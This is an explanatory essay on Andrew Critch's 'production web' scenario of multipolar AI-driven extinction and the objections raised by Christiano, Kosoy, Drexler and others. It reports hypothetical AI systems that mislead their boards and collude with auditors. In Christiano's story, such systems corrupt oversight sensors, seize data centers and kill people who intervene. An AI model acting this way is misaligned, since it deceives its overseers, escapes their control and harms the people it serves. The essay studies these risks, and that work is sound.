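# Objections to Production-Web Extinction from Human Ownership and Aligned AI

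## What is the production web, and how is it supposed to end in extinction?

The production web is a hypothetical network of AI-run companies that supply one another with materials, buildings, power and machines, and can keep operating without human input. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it on March 31, 2021, in the essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, the companies use up or spoil what people need to live, and humanity dies out. Nobody in the story wants that result, and no single machine seizes power. Whether anything like it could happen depends on what the companies' owners want, what those owners can enforce, and what the companies' AI systems are trying to do.

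Much of the early technical work on catastrophic AI risk concerned one powerful system and the people trying to direct it. A future is *unipolar* if one AI system, company or state outmatches all others, and *multipolar* if several are powerful and none dominates. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda from the year before the story, gave reasons to expect many systems directed by many different people and institutions. Once one person or institution can hand important tasks to a capable AI system, its makers have a motive to sell copies and rivals have a motive to imitate it. Outsiders who see how much depends on the system will want a share in running it.

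An AI system's *principal* is the person or body it acts for, such as a shareholder, a board or a government. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single party if it is organized well enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but they leave open when that condition holds. Companies often don't meet it, since boards, managers and shareholders can want different things.

An AI system has *intent alignment* with its operator, or principal, if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave this narrow definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), and most of the debate about the production web relies on it. He used the name "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). With one system and one principal, it is also called "single-single alignment." The definition covers what the system is trying to do, regardless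 of how competent it is. In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant was trying to get what that person wanted. An aligned system may also fail to notice that an action has a bad side effect. The definition mentions only the operator, so a system aligned with a mining company's board is trying to do what the board wants, and the interests of people downstream of the mine matter only as far as the board cares about them or has to.

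### The story

Critch's first version opens with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants," software that analyzes a company's cash flows, work processes and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff for them and even resolve quarrels between employees. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that hold back from automating their decisions fall behind, which pushes the rest to automate further.

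Highly automated companies negotiate and close deals faster than companies that wait for people, so a small economy of trades then grows up among them. It includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company whose robots can build almost anything given raw materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together, these industries can make the machines, buildings and power they run on. One company in the web develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of the companies in the web, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

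So far people have gained, because goods and services are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies' aims have become hard to discern. Critch describes each company as loosely "maximizing production" in its sector, while its real objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that someone tuned for productive business practice early in the software boom. Human-managed banks are too slow for the companies' dealings with one another, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they would follow. The boards of the automated companies are worried and overwhelmed, and cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity." The legal system offers little help, because antitrust policy in the story rests on the consumer welfare standard, a test of whether a company's conduct harms its customers, and the customers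 are benefiting from plentiful, cheap products.

Eventually people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term survival. By then the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended, and involved in supplying basic needs, so nobody can stop them. The companies no longer need to keep people content, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, none of them critical to machines, dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

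Critch describes that last stage in one sentence. He does not say which industries consume the oxygen, how large they would have to be, or how many years the decline takes. Boards appear once in the first version, as bewildered onlookers, and shareholders do not appear.

### Why a machine economy might make the Earth unlivable

Critch and Krueger had already supplied some of the missing reasoning in 2020, in what they called "the human fragility argument." Human bodies need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and air pressure, temperature and radiation within narrow limits. Machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger call a technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth as much as farming and industry have, and no group of humans could stop it even if everyone in the group agreed to. Many of the changes such a technology might bring would, if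 they compounded for long enough, push one of the conditions for human life out of range. They concede that any particular path to that result is unlikely, but argue that there are many such paths.

They applied the argument to an economy of autonomous corporations. If some combination of these companies could sustain and expand itself without people, people would lose the leverage of having something to trade. Most humans would then be unable to bid for their species' preservation, and the economy's resource use and waste would endanger them by default.

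The claim that extinction would follow "by default" relies on two assumptions. The first is that the technology resembles a random draw. Critch and Krueger compare a prepotent technology drawn at random to a planet drawn at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable, but companies that began by selling food and houses to people are hardly a random draw. The second is that nobody has made an effort to keep the technology safe, and Critch and Krueger decline to say how much effort would be enough. They allow that the leading corporations might coordinate to provide, or at least permit, something like social assistance and environmental protection. The argument does establish that human survival in such an economy would depend on somebody choosing to maintain it. Facts about human physiology can't show whether owners and governments with the power to make that choice would do so.

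### The other versions, and the process behind them

Critch told the story four times in the 2021 essay, with different actors but the same ending. In version 1b, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In version 1c, banks automate themselves to keep up with the web, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend money on and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter countries follow or lose significance. Officials who consider a shutdown find that it would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

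The events of version 1d take little more than a year. A fictional company releases free software for building "decentralized autonomous organizations," programs that find and broker deals in a digital currency and keep a cut. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They win over the public with free solar-powered houses, and give cars and yachts to homeowners who might object to falling house prices. In the second year, three of the organizations start covering the planet with factories that build factories, each producing five more a day until its resources run out. To avoid fighting, the three divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors. Version 1d ends with the same sentence about farmland, water and oxygen as version 1a.

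Critch used the repetition to draw attention to what he calls a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, a process that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different moments without changing where the group ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment under the name tkgilbert that roles in a market, such as producer and consumer, explain the result better than the decisions of particular firms do. An analyst would therefore ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies have captured their regulators, before asking what any one company is likely to do.

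In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes it as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that regulates strictly loses industry to a lax neighbor. If he is right, aligning or shutting down one company at a time will not prevent the outcome, because another company will take its place. Critch accepts that giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction is one remedy. He also proposes weakening the pressure itself through rules and forms of bargaining that reward cooperation, and he thinks both remedies are arguably necessary. RAAPs can also be benign. Critch endorses a proposal for a competitive market in regulatory services as a RAAP that could protect society.

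The four versions illustrate the idea, but they are not evidence that the process is robust, because Critch wrote all four endings. They also leave open whether companies that behave this way could count as aligned with anyone.

Parts of the story are older than the essay. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, described an economy of algorithm-run banks and companies that trade with one another and have lost all connection to human purposes. Alexander also raised what became the central objection. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to humans and raise money from them, so people should remain the "stockholders of last resort" however many layers of companies come later. He could see them losing that role only by accident, for instance if each of a hundred layers slightly distorted the aims of the one beneath it.

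### How the story has changed

Critch has retold it at least three times since, and the changes bear on what the story requires. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, reduced the mechanism to four steps:

1. AI spreads during a period when it is useful to the people who adopt it.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand over control, both by automating their own work and by preferring trading partners that are fully automated.
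3. People fail to agree on when, or how much, to slow the process down.
4. Once the loop has closed, no incentive from production or consumption leads the companies to protect human well-being, and they eventually become harmful.

The fourth step covers only what companies buy and sell. It leaves out owners' instructions and the law, which could give a company reasons to protect people even when they are neither its workers nor its customers. Critch and Russell also made the ending less certain. In their best case, humanity shuts the web down and goes through decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine. In the worst case, humanity fights a war with the companies or dies out before it can organize a defense.

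By 2024 Critch was calling the process "extinction by industrial dehumanization." In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he divided industry into a "machine economy," which includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, and a "human economy" of healthcare, farming, education, entertainment and environmental care. In the process he describes, the machine economy grows while the human economy declines. He called this effectively consensual for a small share of people, who would accept AI as humanity's replacement. This differs considerably from his 2021 account, in which nobody chose extinction.

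*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) deals with ownership more directly. In its scenario, humanoid robots gain legal rights, and some countries ban owning sufficiently intelligent machines as a form of slavery. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and later most of the voters. Only a tiny fraction of humans still matter economically, as owners of robots in the places that allow it. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and within a few years most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects. Machines also kill some violent protesters. Most owners lose their power over the machines by law before the food runs out, rather than having it and failing to use it.

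### Lost influence, mass death and extinction

Discussions of these stories tend to conflate three possible outcomes. In the first, humans lose their influence over the economy and the state but go on living, perhaps comfortably. In the second, most humans die but some survive. In the third, every human dies. Writers call the loss of influence *gradual disempowerment* when it happens slowly, as AI replaces human work, without a sudden takeover. The 2021 story ends in what can be called *side-effect extinction*, in which everyone dies as a by-product of activity carried out for other purposes.

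Versions of the production web scenario differ on whether anyone survives. In the 2021 and 2024 versions, everyone dies. Critch and Russell leave open whether anyone survives. Critch and Tsimerman define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, so their scenario does not distinguish extinction from the death of almost everyone.

Critch and Krueger distinguish the point at which humanity can no longer stop a transformation of the Earth from the point at which it can no longer prevent its own extinction. Between the two, people may still be able to steer the transformation. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) gives an idea of how wide the gap could be. It assumes that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power. On that assumption, it estimates that about half of all living people die in expectation and that the probability of extinction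 is around 25 percent, where extinction means that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. These are rough personal guesses about AI that defies its developers, and they don't transfer to companies whose AI serves its owners. Still, they show that someone can assume humans lose control and think extinction improbable. Evidence that automation would strip people of their bargaining power supports the claim that humanity could become unable to stop the transformation. An argument for extinction must also explain why whoever does hold power would let the farmland, water and air be destroyed.

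Critics of the production web doubt that such an argument exists, and they make four claims to support their view. The companies have human owners, who are entitled to what the companies earn and build. AI systems aligned with those owners would not let them die. Courts and governments would step in against companies that endangered everyone's life. Finally, heavy industry could move into space at little cost, leaving the Earth habitable.

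## Would a company run by aligned AI let its shareholders die?

Two alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, raised the ownership objection in the comments under Critch's essay in 2021, and Critch answered them at length. Kosoy wrote that the management assistants and autonomous organizations in the story "are not aligned to the goals of their respective, individual users/owners." If so, the production web is the alignment failure that researchers already feared from one powerful system, repeated in many companies at once.

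Kosoy conceded that having many systems can create problems. Systems that each serve a different user can settle into an outcome that every user likes less than some available alternative, as when fishing fleets empty a shared sea. An aligned system may also have to compete with unaligned ones, which leaves its makers little room to give up performance for safety. But Kosoy found neither problem in the story as Critch told it.

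Critch asked how Kosoy had inferred the misalignment. If the only evidence was the bad ending, Kosoy would be assuming that well-aligned parts cannot together produce a disaster, which is what Critch disputed. He asked for a specific decision that showed a particular system to be badly misaligned with its user. Christiano replied that the story contains few concrete decisions, then went through it passage by passage, asking what an aligned company would have done.

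### Christiano's questions

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes companies with the goal of "maximizing production." Christiano began by asking why a company aligned with its shareholders would have even roughly that goal. Shareholders in a steel company want steel made because it earns them money, which they want for other things. If every AI system in the company is trying to benefit the shareholders, the story needs an explanation of how that aim disappears. Competition does push companies to produce and reinvest a great deal, but Christiano thought we can't infer from this what people eventually do with the proceeds. He added that the same argument would seem to apply to humans trading with one another, who also make many things only as a means to something else.

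He then asked where an aligned company would spend its resources against its shareholders' interests. Such a company would also automate fully, trade with other fast companies and produce about as efficiently as possible. An observer could not distinguish it from the web's other companies until it used its earnings.

Christiano also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to its bewildered board. Even if the companies were stuck in a situation that none of them wanted, an aligned one would welcome human help getting out. He could think of two explanations for the chief executive's behavior. Aligned chief executives might have delegated to unaligned ones, in which case Kosoy was right. Or they might want to help people but would lose to competitors if they did. In that case, he asked, why couldn't they keep accumulating resources in the same way and still follow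 the shareholders' wishes about how to use them?

Finally, he asked about food and air. The web keeps its factories supplied with electricity and materials to the end, so its systems are evidently good at getting what they need. An aligned system would put the same effort into getting its owners what they need to stay alive.

Part of the answer to this last question is that everyone shares the atmosphere. A company that pays to keep it breathable also benefits rivals that paid nothing, so each company might look after its own supplies and neglect the air. But a rich company can still buy food, clean water and sealed buildings with their own oxygen for particular people, such as its shareholders. Sharing the atmosphere could therefore explain why it deteriorates, but not why the shareholders of the richest companies in history die along with everyone else.

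### Critch's answer

Critch objected that Christiano was treating alignment as a property that a system either has or lacks. Critch uses the word for a quantity that can be higher or lower, or for the process of raising it. He argued that treating a number close to 1 as exactly 1 is dangerous because small shortfalls compound. For example, 0.9999 to the power of one million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero, while 1 to any power is still 1. He considered whether a system close enough to perfect alignment would correct itself the rest of the way, but he doubted that the range where this happens is wide, or that anyone could define it without reference to how other parties bargain.

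He then described how a company might lose its alignment. At first the board holds regular "alignment check-ins" with its AI chief executive, and its comments keep the system closer to what the board wants. But the board finds that the meetings make the company sluggish, so it tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch names antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle. In his account, each board gives up control to avoid the *cost of control*, which is the loss a company suffers by keeping people in charge of its decisions.

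This was also his answer about food and air. He suggested that companies bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as production, but fail when the objectives are complicated, such as "safeguarding human values," or reduce production, such as keeping humans alive. Each failure reduces alignment a little.

Christiano asked for an example of successful bargaining. Suppose the United States and China both have widget industries. For Critch's account to work, the two industries would have to cooperate better on making widgets than the countries do on anything else. But an American company that freely gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money and shrink, so competition should eliminate such generosity. Critch answered that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. He worried that the fastest and simplest parts of a company would become the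 best at making deals and gradually take over the rest.

The contrast between simple and complicated objectives seems to me to fit some losses much better than others.

Competition could plausibly weaken good relationships between parents and children, because nobody can write a contract that protects them. But any company can measure the oxygen content of the air, so an agreement to keep it above a certain level is about as simple as an agreement on the price of copper, though harder to enforce.

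### Pleasing the board on the way to its death

Christiano disagreed that Critch's AI chief executive was only slightly misaligned. He wrote that keeping someone "locally happy" with each decision while drifting ever further from what that person really wants is "a paradigm example of being misaligned." He compared it to an assistant who takes your property and won't return it when you ask, unless you check every day in a way that stops the assistant from working quickly. He also considered an assistant misaligned if it behaves well only when you can check, knowing that its other actions lead to your death. Christiano called these central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent.

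The check-in argument conflates two kinds of oversight. Waiting for approval before every decision takes time, so a company with fast rivals has reason to stop doing it. Sending the board a warning takes almost no time, and the AI can keep working while it waits for a reply. A company also doesn't have to slow down to pay a dividend on request or spend part of its income on clean water. Speed can explain why boards stop approving decisions in advance, but not why a system that still wants what its board wants would fail to warn the board members of their approaching deaths, or refuse an instruction to prevent them.

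Another commenter suspected that Critch and Christiano had different ideas of how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can finish one in a couple of days, a system that needs check-ins starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch thought. If each one takes a large share of the effort it took to train the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to get much harder as systems became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market.

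Christiano's definition of intent alignment leaves Critch one possible reply, because it allows an aligned system to make mistakes. An AI chief executive that failed to foresee the damage could help kill its board while trying to serve it. But ordinary people in the story eventually work out what is happening, and by then the companies' systems have outpaced every human institution that deals with them. For the reply to work, those systems would have to be oddly bad at this one kind of forecast, and stay bad at it even as farmland disappeared.

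### When small errors compound

In Critch's arithmetic, each link in a chain keeps 99.99 percent of the aim passed on by the previous link, and nothing restores what is lost. After about 6,900 links, half of the original aim is gone. Scott Alexander's hundred layers of companies form such a chain, though at Critch's error rate they would lose only about 1 percent.

If someone fully restores the aim after every 1,000 links, it never falls below about 90 percent, however long the chain. The direction of the errors also matters. A million errors of one ten-thousandth each add up to 100 if they all go in the same direction, but typically to only about 0.1 if their directions are random, because they mostly cancel.

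It also matters how the systems get their aims. If a million systems each take instructions directly from the owners, they don't form a chain, and each can be 99.99 percent faithful. If the figure instead means that one system in 10,000 goes badly wrong, about a hundred of the million will do so. A flawless outcome is then almost impossible, but it isn't needed if the other 999,900 can contain the hundred.

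Critch has reasons to expect the bad case. Competition favors errors that raise output, so the errors would tend to push in the same direction, and boards that drop their check-ins stop correcting them. The exponent adds no support to these claims about markets and boards. The claims are also weaker if the AI systems aim to stay faithful, because such systems would look for their own errors and report them without waiting for a meeting.

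### Well-aligned companies and a shared atmosphere

One commenter proposed a model that supports Critch's argument better than the arithmetic does. Two AI systems each pursue an objective that is 0.9 parts human values and 0.1 parts control of resources. Both were trained to play Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. If the only equilibrium is for both to compete ruthlessly for resources and make the Earth uninhabitable, they will kill everyone even though each is mostly aligned.

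Whether ruin is an equilibrium depends on how much one system can save by holding back alone. Suppose its restraint gains *s* in human values and loses *r* in resources, both measured on the objective's scale. The system holds back if 0.9*s* is greater than 0.1*r*, or if *s* is more than one-ninth of *r*. Restraint by one system might save a good deal when two systems each do half the damage, but it may save almost nothing when a thousand companies each do a thousandth of the damage, in which case they all carry on.

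Even without the weight on resources, companies perfectly aligned with their own shareholders face the same choice if one company's restraint makes almost no difference to whether its shareholders live, while its profits still benefit them. Perfect alignment inside every company therefore doesn't logically rule out a disaster that all the owners would have paid to avoid. Kosoy raised this possibility at the start, and Christiano agreed that an aligned system "isn't automatically successful at bargaining."

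The commenter who proposed the model also doubted it. A system that plans by predicting what humans would approve of would not play an equilibrium that humans would hate. Systems that bargain badly should also be worse at acquiring resources, so they are unlikely to win. The scenario appears to need systems that bargain well about some aims and badly about others. Kosoy argued that people with aligned but uncooperative AI could have it design cooperative AI, and that the uncooperative AI would have reason to make itself more cooperative. Another commenter asked why many AI chief executives, reasoning separately, wouldn't propose a coordinated slowdown to their boards. The researcher Carl Shulman added that governments with honest AI advisers would step in.

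Critch agreed that the solution is a bargain. He thought people were on course to miss it without new research on bargaining, while the critics thought capable aligned systems could do much of that research themselves. The critics' answer works only if the systems become good at bargaining before their owners have committed to a ruinous race. Still, it makes the story's ending hard to believe, because AI systems that are superb negotiators fail for years to reach the one agreement that would keep their owners alive.

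### How much of the dispute is about a word

Some of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano disappeared once they explained their terms. Critch said he would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to call them misaligned. Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, though he thought it was messier than a single number. He still held that, whichever words are used, the systems in the story know they could do something much better for their principals but don't care, and that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that this is true.

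In the fullest statement of his position, Critch said that the web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, but each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running. He expected this to happen because companies would deploy a system once it was reliable enough to give its own stakeholders a competitive advantage, even if it would not be safe in a world full of such systems.

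Christiano thought the story conflicted with Critch's advice to researchers. Critch had argued that companies would work hard to make AI do what its owners want, so new researchers would do more good by studying cooperation. But in the story, companies adopt less reliable systems because those systems are more capable, and the owners receive nothing from companies they nominally own. That should not happen if commercial incentives are enough to solve alignment. Christiano himself doubted that they were, because he thought many customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that seemed to do a good job, satisfied the board and passed the best audits people could understand.

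Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, commented that the production-web story draws its plausibility from failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would no longer seem very plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. He thereby conceded much of the objection, because good enough alignment within companies would make the story implausible even if coordination stayed poor. His agreement doesn't show that companies will get alignment that good.

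### Share value and shareholders' welfare

Christiano's questions assume that a company's purpose is to benefit its shareholders. The technology researcher Eric Drexler denied that this is true even now, in a comment in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that companies aim to maximize the value of their shares, not value to their shareholders, and called confusing the two "potentially lethal." A company can raise its share price by poisoning the society its shareholders live in, or by locking in and exploiting customers, some of whom own its shares. It can also destroy a competitor whose shares its shareholders also hold, leaving them poorer overall.

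Drexler's point shows that the ownership objection needs a particular kind of alignment. If a board tells an AI to raise the share price, the AI could do exactly that and still harm every shareholder. Christiano had a broader kind of alignment in mind. Elsewhere in the discussion, he wrote that people invest because they expect dividends to spend on a safe and happy life, and expect to be able to vote out a bad chief executive. A system aligned with those wishes would treat the share price as a means, and would not raise it by methods that kill the shareholders.

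A board might still install the narrower system, because share prices are easy to measure and the harm in Drexler's first case falls mostly on people who own no shares in the company. Critch made a related complaint about the present economy, in which many people feel that employers use them for purposes unconnected with their own values. Christiano replied that this shows the economy serving some people better than others, not companies failing their shareholders. Outsiders have reason to worry about a company that harms them to enrich its owners. But in the production-web story, the owners also lose breathable air and die, so a higher share price doesn't benefit them.

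### Christiano's own failure story

A week after Critch's essay, on April 7, 2021, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which resembles Critch's in many ways. AI systems run factories, finance and construction. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and human chief executives mainly decide how to delegate. In Christiano's story, however, companies pay their shareholders, and the numbers in investors' accounts go up. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment argument, so they judge by results, which are good.

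Some early systems cheat, such as a financial adviser that puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by penalizing any fraud that comes to light later, and by adding cameras, satellites and a second layer of auditors to check the first. For a while this works, and the systems learn to avoid anything that humans will eventually recognize as a problem. But as the machinery grows more complicated, other machines build and maintain the sensors, and people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones. Eventually machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centers and replace the training data with endless good news. They stop or kill the humans who try to intervene, and everyone else ends up dead or powerless.

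Christiano said in the comments that every machine in this story is misaligned. Each one searches for plans whose outcome people will judge to be good in hindsight, and none aims to give people what they want. He contrasted this with a story in which machines try to help but their interactions hinder them. He wrote that an aligned watchdog would explain to people how the sensors were likely to fail.

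In the story, correction works on the frauds that people discover, but each correction also trains the systems to hide trouble for longer. A board that never missed a check-in would be no safer, because AI assistants write its human chief executive's talking points. Misaligned AI could therefore cause disaster even if the check-ins continued, and dropping them shouldn't be enough to cause disaster if the AI is aligned. One commenter took the story as a counterexample to the hope that constant vigilance could control somewhat misaligned systems. That hope fits Critch's proposals for better institutions and weaker competition.

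This is still only a story, and Christiano hedged it more than Critch hedged his. He described a world where alignment is harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thought it somewhat improbable that systems would keep pursuing exactly what their training rewarded. Systems with other goals would probably turn against people sooner.

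Competition matters in his version too. For a while, people understand enough to shut down the new factories or leave them idle while experts study them. They do neither, because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and their AI systems can show them good forecasts of what would happen if they stopped and China did not.

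## How much would a competitor gain by giving up on human survival?

Even an aligned company might neglect its owners' safety if protecting them meant losing to a rival that protected nobody. How strong that pressure is depends on the share of resources needed to keep humans alive on a habitable Earth. Christiano told Critch that this share is so small that competition would be "too weak to do anything before the end of time," unless aligning each AI system with its owner turns out to be hard. Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he thought the danger came earlier, while rival powers were still racing to adopt AI.

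Critch and Christiano's dispute began with reinvestment. An owner who reinvests everything grows faster than one who spends part of the income on food and clean water, so the economy should gradually fill up with owners who spend nothing on people. Critch expected this to end in an economy of machines that only invest, which he considered incompatible with human existence. Christiano thought the process would take far too long to matter.

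### The savings example

Christiano imagined an economy in which the average savings rate is 99 percent and one owner saves only 95 percent. He wrote that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. He didn't show the calculation, and the result depends on what the savings rate is a percentage of.

If it is a percentage of returns, the owner's wealth grows at 95/99 of the economy's rate. When the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000, the owner's wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so the owner's share has fallen by about 31 percent.

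Suppose instead that the spending is a percentage of wealth, and that each time the economy doubles, this owner keeps 95 percent where the average owner keeps 99. The owner's share then shrinks by about 4 percent per doubling. The economy takes about 13.3 doublings to grow 10,000-fold, and (95/99)^13.3 is about 0.58, so the share falls by about 42 percent. This is closer to Christiano's figure. On either reading, an owner who spends five times as much as the average still ends up thousands of times richer.

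The 95 percent saver keeps much less of its share if growth is slow. If owners spend those percentages of their wealth every year and the economy grows by 3 percent a year, 10,000-fold growth takes about 312 years, and the 95 percent saver ends with less than three millionths of its original share. Christiano's example therefore works best for an economy that grows very fast, as the production web does.

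He added that taxes already transfer much more than this from high savers to low savers. For the highest savers to win, low-tax countries would have to outgrow the rest, which he expected to happen even more slowly. He thought that over such long periods, wars would redistribute far more wealth than differences in saving would.

The example also treats the cost of survival as a fixed percentage, although people don't need more food when the economy grows. This cost also came up in an online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which argued that AI could weaken human influence over economies, cultures and states as it replaces human labor and thinking. A critic of the paper estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1 percent of world output. Another participant objected that letting people live as comfortably as they do today would cost closer to 100 percent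 of today's output.

Suppose one group of owners pays a fixed sum every year to support people and reinvests the rest of its income, while a rival group with the same starting wealth and rate of return reinvests everything. In the long run, the first group's wealth falls short of its rival's by the fraction of its *initial* income that the fixed sum takes up. If the sum is 1 percent of initial income, the group ends up 1 percent poorer than its rival and falls no further behind, because growth soon makes the payment negligible. If the sum is half of initial income, the group ends up with half its rival's wealth. If it is all of initial income, the group never starts growing.

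Feeding everyone would therefore barely slow a competitor, but promising today's living standards from the first day could severely handicap it. A group in a close race could provide necessities first and raise living standards later, once that had become cheap. These calculations leave out what industry would lose by sparing farmland, water and air. That loss depends on how much industry there is and where it could go.

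### Shulman's colonists

For the very long run, Christiano cited Carl Shulman's essay *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). Shulman imagined two civilizations that begin colonizing the universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill it with people leading happy, interesting lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible.

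Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could also expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives only after reaching the most distant accessible galaxies. Their self-replicating probes would need extra instructions to make that switch. He guessed that these might add a billionth to each probe's data and, since the data would be a small part of the probe, slow it by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a smaller effect than that of meteorite impacts or uneven distances between stars.

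In this argument, a small handicap stays small because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so colonists can compete only over a limited region. If unclaimed resources extended forever in every direction, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything. Shulman also expected the instructions to survive the trip, since computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors far better than animals can.

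The economist Robin Hanson commented that the strategy would work for patient enough colonists but required "a lot of foresight and self-control." Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

The essay supports Christiano's claim about values better than his claim about survival. The Eudaimonians can wait billions of years to create happy people, because those people don't exist yet, but people alive now need food and air throughout the competition. Owners or governments have to pay to support them from the beginning, when this takes the largest share of income.

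The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted this kind of disadvantage in a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He discussed the "strategy-stealing assumption," which holds roughly that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, and differ only in how they use the resources afterward. This assumption could fail if, for example, good agents have to protect "frail biological humans" while their rivals do not.

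Locusts could also break the assumption by destroying things that others want to keep. In Carlsmith's example, they might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Other competitors might agree to stop wasting resources they all want to use, but Locusts would have no reason to join such an agreement, because consuming resources is their goal. One commenter was less worried. He put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent, and estimated that leaving Locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's value.

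### A ruthless subculture

Critch did not think the long-run figures answered his concern. He asked Christiano to imagine two rival cultures, A and B, that both have transformative AI and are trying to preserve human values. Inside A, a subculture forms that puts efficient business ahead of those values. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and agree on rules against it.

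The subculture comes to dominate public discussion in A and makes A more productive, for example by building fully automated companies. A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow. Each advantage is too small to alarm regulators, but together they become large. Power passes to people who don't care whether humanity survives, and the AI in this version does what they want. Eventually they lose control of their own existence too, by choice or through carelessness.

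Christiano asked why a subculture that wants power for its own sake would outcompete people who care about human flourishing, since they can also invest their money for future influence. Critch answered that their easiest way to gain influence might be to invest in the subculture's companies or copy them, which would create more such companies. The companies' shared desire for power would help them coordinate, and they would have reason to deceive the people who care about human flourishing about where this was leading. Christiano agreed that the subculture would have an advantage once those people were copying it, but he still wanted to know what had made it worth copying in the first place.

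Critch also drew on a suggestion by the writer Wei Dai that groups with unified values may outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate better, and that AI could increase this advantage. Christiano thought the suggestion didn't fit the production web, whose companies compete for profit and so have no more reason to share infrastructure freely than his widget makers had to share their methods. Also, two companies that each want power for themselves don't have unified values, because they are competing for the same power.

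Higher savings alone couldn't make the subculture dominant in any reasonable time. If it starts with 1 percent of A's wealth and keeps 99 percent of what it has at each doubling, while everyone else keeps 95 percent, it would need about 111 doublings to own half of A. By then, A's economy would have grown more than 10³⁰-fold. If the subculture's wealth instead doubles twice each time everyone else's doubles once, because its companies never wait for human decisions, it would own half of A after fewer than seven of everyone else's doublings. Critch's example requires an advantage of about this size, and automating decisions is a far more plausible source of it than saving on food.

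*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason why such a subculture might get further than ruthless groups did in the past. Until now, cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. That constraint will disappear if AI makes human labor obsolete. A culture could then let people die without losing their labor, but it would gain only what it had been spending to keep them alive.

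### A contest that only one team survives

In the 2025 debate, a defender of the gradual disempowerment argument proposed a model in which a small difference matters much more. Two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B, compete for a week, and only the team that is stronger at the end survives. Humans start in charge of both teams, and each team decides whether to keep them in charge for the week. Team A's humans tell their AI to maximize the team's power. Team B's humans give the same instruction but add that they must be certain to remain in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive, but with its humans no longer in power.

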